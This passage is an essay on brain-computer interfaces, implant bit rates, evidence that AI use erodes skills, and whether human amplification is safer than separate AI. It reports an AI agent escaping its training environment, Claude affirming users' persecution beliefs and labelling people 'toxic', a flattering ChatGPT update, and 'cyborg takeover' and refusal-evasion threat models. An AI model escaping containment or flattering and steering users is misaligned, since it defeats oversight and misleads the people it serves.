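A more serious gap is that all these measurements depend on people using their bodies, even if only to report what they remember. A faster stream of plans or meanings could exist in the brain without showing up in them. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, calls the speed of such a stream an open empirical question but doubts that it is orders of magnitude faster than the measured rates. Mammals' brains grew several thousandfold during evolution, while the timing of their rhythms hardly changed,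 perhaps because muscles kept working at much the same speed. This gives some support to Jiang's doubt, but the timing of brain rhythms isn't a direct measure of how much a person can think in a second.

Jiang also describes how an interface could collect more than its user expresses. It might pick up surprise, tiredness, a word the user considered and rejected, or a movement the user was about to make. Software could save time by using these signals to guess what the user wants. But the user didn't mean to say the rejected word, so they would still have to approve the guesses at their own speed.

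The output reply therefore has less support than it first seems to. The average person types 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method. Comfortable speech, at 160 words a minute, reaches about 13 bits per second, so a healthy person can already get a threefold gain by dictating. Beyond that, thinking soon takes most of the time. If someone takes a minute to decide what to ask an AI system and ten seconds to type it, an instant connection would save only a seventh of the total.

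People can still direct a computer usefully at a low data rate, since even a one-bit choice can determine a lot, as in Ashby's plumber example. Clearly presented options would probably help them more than a faster connection.

### Implants in late 2026

In late November the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that companies use to seek approval for sale, in patients with ALS, a disease that gradually causes paralysis (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). The device is still experimental. Neuralink said it had worked with more than 30 participants, according to Silverman in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The number of recipients has grown more slowly than the company hoped. *Neuralink statistics*, from the fan-run tracker ElonX, lists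 19 at the end of 2025, when an earlier plan for investors had called for 38.

Neuralink measures cursor control with a game called Webgrid, in which the user has to click on whichever square of a grid lights up. Researchers usually score such tests as

bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

where *N* is the number of squares. In a grid of 30 by 30, each correct click is worth about 9.8 bits, so a user who makes one per second without mistakes scores 9.8.

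ElonX gives personal records for six recipients, from 4.93 to 10.39 bits per second, with two above 10. Able-bodied people score 8 to 10 with a mouse, according to Neuralink's figures in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The best recipients therefore match or slightly exceed able-bodied mouse users, which is remarkable for people who cannot move their hands.

Scores from different tests are hard to compare. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports that a mouse reached only 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second on another kind of pointing task, while Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery, reached 0.3 to 0.5. Companies that hope to avoid surgery will have to improve on this a great deal.

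For writing, the research group BrainGate tested an implant with two paralysed people, who tried to move their fingers as if typing. Software turned the brain signals into letters, and a language model corrected the result. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that one participant reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute and got 1.6% of the words wrong. The other reached 47 characters a minute with 81% accuracy, according to Smithsonian magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts*. (Smithsonian says the faster typist was the one with ALS, while Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* says it was the one with a spinal cord injury.)

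The typing implant also shows that bit rates can easily mislead, because they depend on how the information is counted. Participants chose among 30 finger movements. If all 30 were equally likely, each movement would carry 4.9 bits and the faster participant would reach 9 bits per second, about the same as a Neuralink cursor. The same performance is only 1.8 bits per second if it is counted as English text, at 1 bit per character.

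Speech implants read the signals for attempted speech. In a 2023 trial by Francis Willett and colleagues, one participant reached 62 words a minute, but the software got about a quarter of the words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000. A year later, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported 97.5% accuracy with a vocabulary that size, though their participant, Casey Harrell, spoke at only about 32 words a minute. Tesla North reports a typing speed of 40 words a minute with Neuralink's implant and a goal of 140 for its speech implant.

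The table converts all of these to Zheng and Meister's measure, without subtracting anything for errors:

| Method | Words per minute | Wrong words | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable speech | 160 | – | 13 |
| Very good typist | 120 | – | 10 |
| Speech implant, 2023 | 62 | about 24% | 5.2 |
| Average typist | 51 | – | 4.3 |
| Neuralink typing | 40 | not given | 3.3 |
| Speech implant, 2024 | 32 | 2.5% | 2.7 |
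| BrainGate typing, faster participant | 22 | 1.6% | 1.8 |

Only the least accurate implant is faster than an average typist, and none comes close to the speed of ordinary speech. Each figure comes from one person, and developers are improving the devices quickly. For someone who cannot speak or type, even the speed in the last row is an enormous gain.

Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a much higher rate of more than 200 bits per second, five times the company's own figure for transcribed speech and twice what Vinge wanted for stroke patients. The company played sequences of tones to sheep, and software used activity in the brain's hearing area to guess which tones they had heard. The score is the mutual information between the real tones and the guesses, meaning how much the guesses reveal about what was played. This fairly tests how much the device can pick up, but the sheep didn't choose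 the tones, so the score doesn't measure how fast an animal or a person could express anything.

An implant may need to record data at a high rate even to decode a slow message. Angle compares it to a traffic camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate even though the plate contains only a few characters. Better electrodes should therefore make implants more accurate and more comfortable to use, which is reason enough to build them. But they will speed up communication only until it is as fast as the user can decide what to say.

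### How long implants last and what they can write

Implants are becoming reliable enough for everyday life. *Living life through a brain-computer interface* reports that Harrell has used his at home almost every day for nearly two years, without a researcher present, and that its accuracy has stayed stable. ElonX reports that in 2025, Neuralink's first 12 users used theirs for an average of 7 hours and 40 minutes a day.

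Blackwell (2026), in *21 People Have Brain Chips. Here's What Actually Happened to Them*, writes that 85% of the electrodes failed in Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh. He still has one of the highest cursor scores on ElonX's list, at 9.51. Blackwell also reports no safety problems in six people who used a Synchron device for a year. That device sits in a blood vessel, so implanting it doesn't require opening the skull, but it carries only 1 or 2 bits per second, according to Paradromics' comparison.

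Writing information into the nervous system is much harder than reading it, except in hearing, where cochlear implants have worked for decades. Electrodes in the brain can produce crude feelings of touch. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues (2021) found that this feedback roughly halved the time a paralysed man needed to grasp and move objects with a robotic arm.

Sight has been harder to restore. Zheng and Meister write that everyone who received an early retinal implant remained legally blind, and that the main companies went out of business. Since then, Frank Holz and colleagues (2025) have reported that a newer retinal implant let most participants with a common form of age-related blindness read letters again. Neuralink is planning an implant for the visual cortex called Blindsight. According to Neurotech Reports, its chip has 1,680 channels, while the optic nerve has about a million fibres.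 Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* names only one recipient so far, a blind cat called Kaya, and lists the human study as upcoming.

All of these devices restore a sense that people normally have. Nobody has written a fact or a skill into a human brain. Jiang thinks skills will be especially hard to transfer, because a pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands, muscles and years of practice, and would not suit another person's. Stimulation might help people learn faster, but they would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether facts could be written in. Bostrom doubted it, because each brain stores knowledge differently.

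### Whether any device makes healthy people think better

Nobody has shown that a brain-computer interface improves reasoning or memory in healthy people. The implant trials have not tested this, since they enrol people with paralysis, lost speech or other serious conditions. Contrary Research says that Neuralink plans to explore enhancement later.

The nearest results concern memory. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) stimulated the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there. The stimulation imitated each patient's own patterns of activity and improved performance on memory tests by about a third. But many of these patients already had memory problems, so the device may have repaired something that would work well in a healthy brain. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2022) applied weak electric currents through the scalps of healthy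 people aged 65 to 88 and found improvements in memory that lasted at least a month. This is better evidence that stimulation can help healthy people, but studies of such methods have often disagreed, and this one didn't connect anyone to a computer that did part of their thinking.

Detecting a real gain from merging would require a stricter comparison than any of these trials made. If volunteers with an implant and an AI system solved harder problems than before, the AI alone might account for the improvement. Researchers would have to give the same people the same AI through a screen and keyboard, and find that they still did clearly better with the implant. For a device that stimulates the brain, researchers could test volunteers on problems they had not practised, switching the stimulation on and off without telling them. Since few surgeons would operate on healthy people for this, the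 first evidence will probably come from paralysed patients whose memory and reasoning are normal.

A speed record could be an earlier sign. If an implant user sustained well over 50 bits per second with few errors, while making unpredictable choices of their own, Zheng and Meister's limit would be wrong, and Musk's claim that fingers slow people down would look much more plausible.

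## Do people who think with machines keep their own skill and judgement?

People direct a computer mostly by deciding what they want from it and whether to accept what it produces. Even a perfect connection would be little use to someone who could no longer do either well. When a machine takes over much of the thinking, it could change three things:

- how well people perform while they have the tool
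- how well they can do the task without it
- how well they judge when to follow it

Using a machine can affect a person's performance, skill and judgement differently. A driver with satellite navigation may arrive on time more often and forget how to read a map, but still notice when the directions lead towards a flooded road. Another driver may read maps as well as ever but never check one, because the device never indicates that its directions might be wrong.

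Employers mostly see how people perform with the tool. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI use have the same bias, because they capture people applying skills they already have far more readily than people learning new ones. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning on a large scale, but if it were, employment and productivity figures might not show it until the people who learned before AI had retired.

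### Getting the answer and learning how

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 got practice marks 48% higher than those of students without AI, but their marks were 17% lower in the exam that followed, which everyone took unaided. Other students used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and avoided giving away the answer. Their practice marks were 127% higher, but they did only about as well in the exam as students without AI.

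*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar loss among adults who could already program. In the study, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%), a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* of 0.74).

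The AI group gained little in return. Everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time, but the AI group was not significantly faster on average. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. Finding errors is also the skill people most need when supervising AI-written code.

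Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
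| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 33%, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged 69%. These groups are small, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have asked better questions and learned more. Still, asking only about concepts took barely longer than handing over the whole task. The experiment lasted about an hour and used a chatbot that is now old. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents, which require less thought about what to ask.

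*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a study of about the same size, received far more attention. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, and recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

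The study cannot show that ChatGPT damages the brain, although some commentators took the finding as proof that it does. A brain that has less writing to do will probably be less active, just as legs are in a lift. The best test of a lasting effect was a fourth session in which ChatGPT users had to write unaided, but only nine of them took part. In a published comment, Milos Stankovic and colleagues criticised the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in how the results were reported. The failure to quote is easier to interpret, because it means that many of the ChatGPT users had produced an essay without taking in its content.

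### Experts who used AI every day

Students may never acquire a skill if AI does the work, and experts could lose one they have had for decades. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out growths in the bowel, using it on some days and not others. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average. Before the clinics had AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

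The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, no better than the doctors' rate before the clinics introduced it. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if AI caused the decline, earlier trials may have exaggerated its benefits. A trial that compares examinations with and without AI will show a gain even if the only change is that the doctors have got worse at working without it.

The decline may have other causes. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which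 can greatly affect how much they find. If busier doctors hurried, detection could have fallen without any loss of skill.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in this study alone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, have since run a larger trial in Norway, with 13 doctors and 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

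| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant improvement was among less experienced doctors while they had AI. Adjusted for differences between patients, their results without AI were about the same at the end as at the start, so they had neither gained nor lost skill by using it.

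Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations in months when they were also using AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect in Poland might therefore have been temporary. Perhaps doctors who are used to having help look less carefully on the days without it, and recover once they know it is gone for good. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

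AI might even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025) that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who trained without it, though the study included only six doctors.

### What the better studies of students show

Research on AI in education is plentiful and mostly weak. Barshay's *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (2026) describes an audit of 39 studies that pool the results of others. All 39 had favoured AI, and the audit found serious flaws in them. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) reports that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in the hub's Stanford repository at the end of June met the reviewers' standard for showing cause and effect.

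From these studies, Walker, Fesler and colleagues concluded that students are more likely to learn when AI explains material or guides their practice than when it does the work for them, although neither use helps consistently. One of the studies looked for signs of copying on an online mathematics platform, where students can easily paste a word problem into a chatbot but not a problem that depends on a graph. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time practising the word problems than the graph problems, and their results on word problems in supervised tests also worsened relative to their results on graph problems.

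In two other studies, American college students who used ordinary chatbots to study unfamiliar material later did better on tests taken without AI. Some gains lasted between three days and a week. However, several other AI tutors did no better than ordinary materials, and Walker and colleagues found no evidence about whether any gains last much longer than a week. Students often enjoyed learning more when they used AI, even when they didn't learn more, so their enthusiasm is a poor guide to how much they learned.

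The economist David Deming started the year as a sceptic and changed his mind. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) covers 75 studies, of which 49 had broadly positive results, 16 had mixed or null results and 10 had negative results. Because researchers sometimes publish only results they like, Deming also looked at 14 studies whose plans were on record before the data came in. Nine of these were positive, almost the same proportion. This is encouraging, but these counts don't show how large the gains were, and a tool that students use as part of a lesson may work much better than a chatbot they use alone just before a deadline.

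Similar-sounding AI tools can have opposite effects. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports on an AI tutor that may have helped struggling middle-school students with mathematics and an AI assistant that made college students less engaged and lowered their grades.

The effect may also depend on how ambitious the learner is. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two elite contests. One explanation is that these contests, where nobody can use AI, select people who practise with its help rather than letting it do their practice for them. If this is right, AI could widen the gap between the best programmers and the rest. But users chose how to practise, so the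 elite group may simply have been better at learning.

### Judging when to follow the machine

Someone can keep a skill and still not use it when a machine offers an answer. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time, and the most experienced 45%. This suggests that people who never acquire a skill will be worse at noticing when the machine is wrong.

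Personal decisions often have no correct answer against which to check someone's judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. It found severe potential for these harms in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, most often in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Even at that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day could have thousands of them.

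In one pattern, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude supplied the text, the emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending it. Some users who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". In other conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that people were persecuting them, or called someone in their lives "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side.

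Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could not see what people did after a conversation. They also had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether someone who copied a message from Claude would otherwise have copied one from a friend. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, which is worrying because developers use such ratings to train AI systems. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, and the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed over that time.

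### When losing a skill is no loss

Sharma and colleagues think people can lose some skills without becoming less able to run their lives. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where they want to go. The extended mind thesis supports a more general version of this argument. If a tool can be part of a person's mind, a skill that moves from the brain to the tool is still in the mind. On this view, Otto, the man with Alzheimer's disease in Clark and Chalmers's example, has a poor memory only if we don't count his notebook.

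This defence works only if the tool is always available, trustworthy and the person's own. Even GPS does not always meet the first condition, which matters more to a navy than to a holidaymaker. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in the late 1990s and started again in 2015, partly because an enemy might attack the satellites.

Commercial AI services are much less dependable than a notebook. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks because of a dispute with the country's data protection authority. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o overnight. Many users were upset, and within days the company restored the old model, but only for paying customers. People can protect themselves by running an open model on their own computer, since nobody else can change, reprice or withdraw a file they already have. They need suitable hardware, though, and usually have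 to accept a less capable model.

It is harder to know whether an AI service deserves trust. Erler and Müller warn that a company could program an AI adviser to steer users towards choices that suit the company or its business partners. An adviser can also go wrong by accident, as in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users so much that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Users noticed because they could still recognise flattery. A slight decline in the quality of medical or legal advice would have been much harder to notice, especially for users who had stopped learning about medicine or law themselves.

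Not everyone needs to be able to check an AI's advice. Most people can't tell whether a bridge is safe, and they reasonably rely on engineers who can. Erler and Müller suggest certifying AI advisers in a similar way and requiring them to give detailed reasons for each recommendation. This could work well as long as enough experts remain. But if the next generation learns with tools that do the work for them, fewer people may be able to certify the advisers.

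Whether the tool is the person's own depends a great deal on what it does. Otto wrote his notebook himself, and an AI system that searches a person's notes and reminds them of their earlier arguments comes fairly close to this. A system that writes their love letters does not, and some users realized this after sending the letters and regretted it.

So the defence is convincing for skills such as arithmetic, where the tool is cheap, has many substitutes and rarely makes mistakes. It is much weaker for finding errors or working out what one wants, because people need these abilities to judge whether they should still trust a tool.

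### Designs that protect skill

Giving hints is the best-known alternative to giving answers. In Turkey, hints prevented the harm that an ordinary chatbot caused, and some tutors that respond with questions have produced short-term gains. In March, Fesler, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, thought that tools with such teaching safeguards looked more promising than others. By November there were more studies, and Walker and colleagues found that educational AI tools did not always do better than general chatbots. The safeguards can work, but a tool that its makers call a tutor may not help people learn.

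Another approach is to make people try first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this with 199 people who made decisions with AI advice. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the advice, while others had to wait for it or click to request it. People followed bad advice less often with these designs than when the AI explained its advice. Walker and colleagues also report evidence that students trust AI less readily if they work independently first. The effect on learning is less clear, because studies of when to offer help have disagreed. Deming nevertheless advises students to do their own thinking first and then use AI as a tutor and critic, which seems sensible because using AI first can go badly.

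A small cost might also discourage people from asking too soon. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse in the final round. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the result doesn't prove that the help made them worse.

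Schools and employers could also set aside time for work without AI. The Polish clinics were in effect already doing this, since the AI was off for almost half of the examinations after they introduced it. If AI did weaken the doctors' attention, alternating did not prevent it. Bans are also hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it despite explicit warnings. Deming describes a course at Brown University that banned AI, where the average mark was 96% on a take-home exam and 49% on a supervised one. Supervised tests show who has learned something and give students a reason to practise.

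In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) proposes training people's judgement directly by letting AI fool them in a low-stakes course. The idea is plausible because brief exposure to manipulative techniques has helped people recognise misinformation, but Komissarov acknowledges that nobody has properly tested it for AI.

Even designs that work may not sell. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave their lowest ratings to the designs that did most to stop them relying on bad advice. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that people gave high ratings to conversations that could lead them astray. A company that competes for users therefore has a reason to make its product answer at once. Schools and hospitals can insist on slower designs when they buy AI for their students and staff, and they have reason to, because they suffer the consequences if people's skills decline.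 People who use a chatbot on their own have to make the extra effort themselves each time.

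## Is amplifying people safer than building separate machines?

Someone who keeps their own skill and judgement while working with a strong AI system can do far more than before, so other people have to worry about what that person will do. In 1993, Vinge hoped that intelligence amplification would provide some "clearly safer" routes to superhuman intelligence because it keeps people involved. After going through his own proposals, he was sure only that people should consider them and that they might give humanity more options, and he had two doubts about safety.

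Vinge gave two reasons to doubt that intelligence amplification (IA) is safer. The first came from an informal reviewer of his essay, who pointed out that IA for individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". The second was that humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, even though losers in the modern world can often copy the winners or join them. Vinge thought that a mind built from scratch might be much gentler than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

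The safety case for building separate machines is weaker than it was in 1993. Developers now train AI systems on human writing, which contains plenty of aggression, and then reward them for completing tasks. A system trained this way can cause trouble without being aggressive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. Along with aggression, evolution gave people affection and shame, which nobody knows how to build reliably into a machine.

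Vinge had been writing about amplified minds since the 1960s. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* lists one of his first stories, "Bookworm, Run!", as fiction about IA. In the story, a chimpanzee with a computer link to its brain breaks out of a secret government laboratory. When Vinge proposed a sequel about the first amplified human, the editor John W. Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. It is hard to promise that a much cleverer person would be safe if no one can work out what that person would do.

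### Starting from human values

The main argument for IA is that a person already has values. Ashby's designer could easily forget to rule out conscripting the unemployed, but an ordinary person already knows that this would be cheating. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the general strategy augmentation. It starts with a mind that has acceptable motives and makes it more capable, so nobody has to write the motives down. Bostrom also saw that this process might change the motives.

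Even if a person's motives stay the same, they may lead to worse behaviour when that person has much more power. Most people have never been able to take whatever they wanted unopposed, so their usual good behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do if they could.

A partial answer is to amplify many people so that they can stop each other. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* describes the aim as a balance of power in which no small group can dominate everyone else. It adds that the balance would also be wrong if any malicious person could easily harm thousands or millions of people.

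These two requirements conflict. Suppose that amplification gives each person who has it the power to cause a disaster, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year. If a hundred people have this power, the chance that at least one of them tries is about 0.01% a year. If a million people have it, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

A hundred amplified people would be a sinister elite, but among a million, somebody would probably do something terrible within two years. That estimate holds only if the other amplified people can't prevent the disaster. If amplification helps defenders more than attackers, wide access could be much safer. So the argument that IA spreads power is reassuring only where defence is easier than attack.

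### Making people smarter while AI waits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than twenty years that superintelligence could kill everyone, wants governments to halt advanced AI everywhere and hopes that people will use the time to make some humans smart enough to solve the problem of AI safety. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He said he might exempt AI systems trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, as long as they never learned from internet text or reached the point of talking or planning.

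Yudkowsky thinks safety researchers need to be smarter because they may not get a second try. Engineers normally learn from failures, but a failed superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it. The researchers would have to know that a design will work before anyone runs it. People are generally bad at knowing this in advance, including very clever people who are attached to their own ideas.

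Enhancement is also slow, which gives everyone else time to notice mistakes. One possible method is to choose among embryos by their genes. This is the biological route that Vinge listed separately from IA, but supporters make the same case for its safety. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom assumed that scientists could predict enough from DNA for the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos to vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of ten embryos would gain

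1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points

Choosing the best of a hundred embryos would gain about 19 IQ points if DNA predicted intelligence well. Actual predictions were much weaker, and Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the top-scoring embryo would gain only about 2.5 points. A child born in 2028 would also be unlikely to begin a research career before 2050.

This is far too late unless AI development is halted. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. Yudkowsky's plan therefore depends mainly on the halt, which is hard to achieve because companies and countries are competing. If governments could enforce a halt for thirty years, ordinary researchers would also have thirty more years to work on safety, and enhancement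 would matter only if they would still fail.

The enhanced people might not stick to the plan, either. Some of them would probably be better at building AI than anyone alive today, and they could decide to end the halt.

A researcher who posts as viemccoy resigned from OpenAI in December 2026 to work on a less drastic version, which supporters call "coevolution". In posts quoted in *Coevolution* (Huffman, 2026), viemccoy predicts that the present course will end with machines ruling humans, kindly enough, as keepers rule zoo animals. Viemccoy wants AI companies to slow down while people use "neurotech" to make themselves smarter, so that they are better informed when they decide whether to let AI improve itself. Unlike Yudkowsky, viemccoy is happy for today's AI systems to help. Huffman, a software engineer, is sceptical and says the difficulty lies in the details. One of them is that no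 brain-computer interface has yet improved a healthy person's reasoning, so companies would be slowing down for a technology that may not arrive.

### Models as extensions of researchers

People who expect no halt have looked for a strategy that works immediately. In 2023 a group of AI safety researchers proposed one called "cyborgism", a name coined by Connor Leahy of the company Conjecture. The group thought training AI systems to act as independent agents was dangerous and unnecessary. Researchers would use language models to extend their own thinking instead of handing safety research to such agents.

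The proposal relied on models trained only to continue a text, not yet to behave as assistants. A researcher writes part of an argument, and the model produces several continuations. The researcher keeps one, edits it or returns to an earlier fork, and software called Loom displays the branches as a tree. If the model offers eight continuations each time, each choice amounts to 3 bits in Ashby's terms. After ten forks the researcher has picked one path out of about a billion.

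The model influences the direction of the work by determining which eight continuations appear, even though the proposers wanted only the human to steer. A researcher may not notice the options it leaves out. Critics objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person is still in control of such a combination. One early user described losing the barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text. Other critics doubted that research would go much faster, because the human would still be the slow component, and one guessed that the gain would be below 50%.

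The strategy also has to speed up safety research more than it speeds up everything else. Suppose that at today's pace, safety research would take *S* years to find a solution, and other researchers would take *C* years to build a dangerous AI. If amplification makes safety research *s* times faster and the building of AI *c* times faster, safety comes first only if

*S*/*s* < *C*/*c*, or in other words *s*/*c* > *S*/*C*

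If safety needs twenty years and dangerous AI needs ten, doubling the speed of both cuts these to ten and five, and the dangerous AI still comes first. For safety to come first, safety research would have to speed up by more than twice the factor that AI development does. Yudkowsky's halt would meet this condition by stopping AI development, which reduces *c* to zero. Cyborgism has to meet it by helping safety researchers more than it helps everyone else, and its proposers listed speeding up AI research in general among the ways it could do harm.

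### How amplified people could add to the danger

So far AI seems to have helped the people building it more than the people working on its safety. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, while models are still weak at judging whether a test or an argument is good, which is a large part of safety research. This suggests *c* is currently larger than *s*, although better models could change that.

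Even studying how AI makes researchers more productive is risky, because anyone who learns exactly how it does so also learns how to build AI faster. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted evidence to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Research on interfaces has the same problem, since Vinge was probably right that advances in IA also help AI. The brain signals that Pugnet wants to use as training data might help AI understand people, but developers could also use them to make a separate machine more capable.

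In *Cyborg Takeover*, Soundar and alkjash (2026) warn that a human closely integrated with an AI could try to take power, a danger that doesn't depend on any machine acting by itself. They call this combination a cyborg and argue that cyborgs will probably become dangerously capable before AI alone does. They say earlier writers on the subject mostly asked how to do good during this period and neglected this danger.

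They start with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude. They were surprised that OpenAI didn't prove it first. Mathematicians generally thought ChatGPT was better at research, and on one list it has about four times as many results as Claude. OpenAI also had a professional mathematics team and had published the best previous result on the problem, while Alpöge appeared to be working on mathematics in his spare time. If Claude was the weaker model, Alpöge may be the reason the two of them found the proof first.

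This is suggestive, but it is only one case. Alpöge may have had a better model than the public did, or may have chosen a lucky approach. Soundar and alkjash call their own essay "paranoid speculation". Still, their general claim fits the period in chess when mixed teams did better than computers alone. If strong mixed teams also arrive first in other fields, people will have to deal with dangerous cyborgs before dangerous machines.

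They also argue that safety measures designed for AI systems will not be enough. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests and monitor what it does. But a person can divide a harmful project into harmless-looking requests and do the remaining parts alone. The person also has legal rights, money and friends, and can't be switched off. Societies have other ways to restrain people, such as courts and police, but these developed for offenders about as capable as the people trying to catch them.

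Soundar and alkjash expect cyborgs to become more capable even if AI research pauses, because more people will adopt existing models and interfaces will improve. Yudkowsky and viemccoy expect and hope for almost exactly this, but the four disagree about whether it would make the world safer. Much depends on who gains the ability. A dozen enhanced safety researchers who publish their work would be very different from a dozen equally capable people working in secret for a government.

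### Keeping machines within human reach

Another approach is to stop machines from getting too far ahead of people. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed this in November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026). Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

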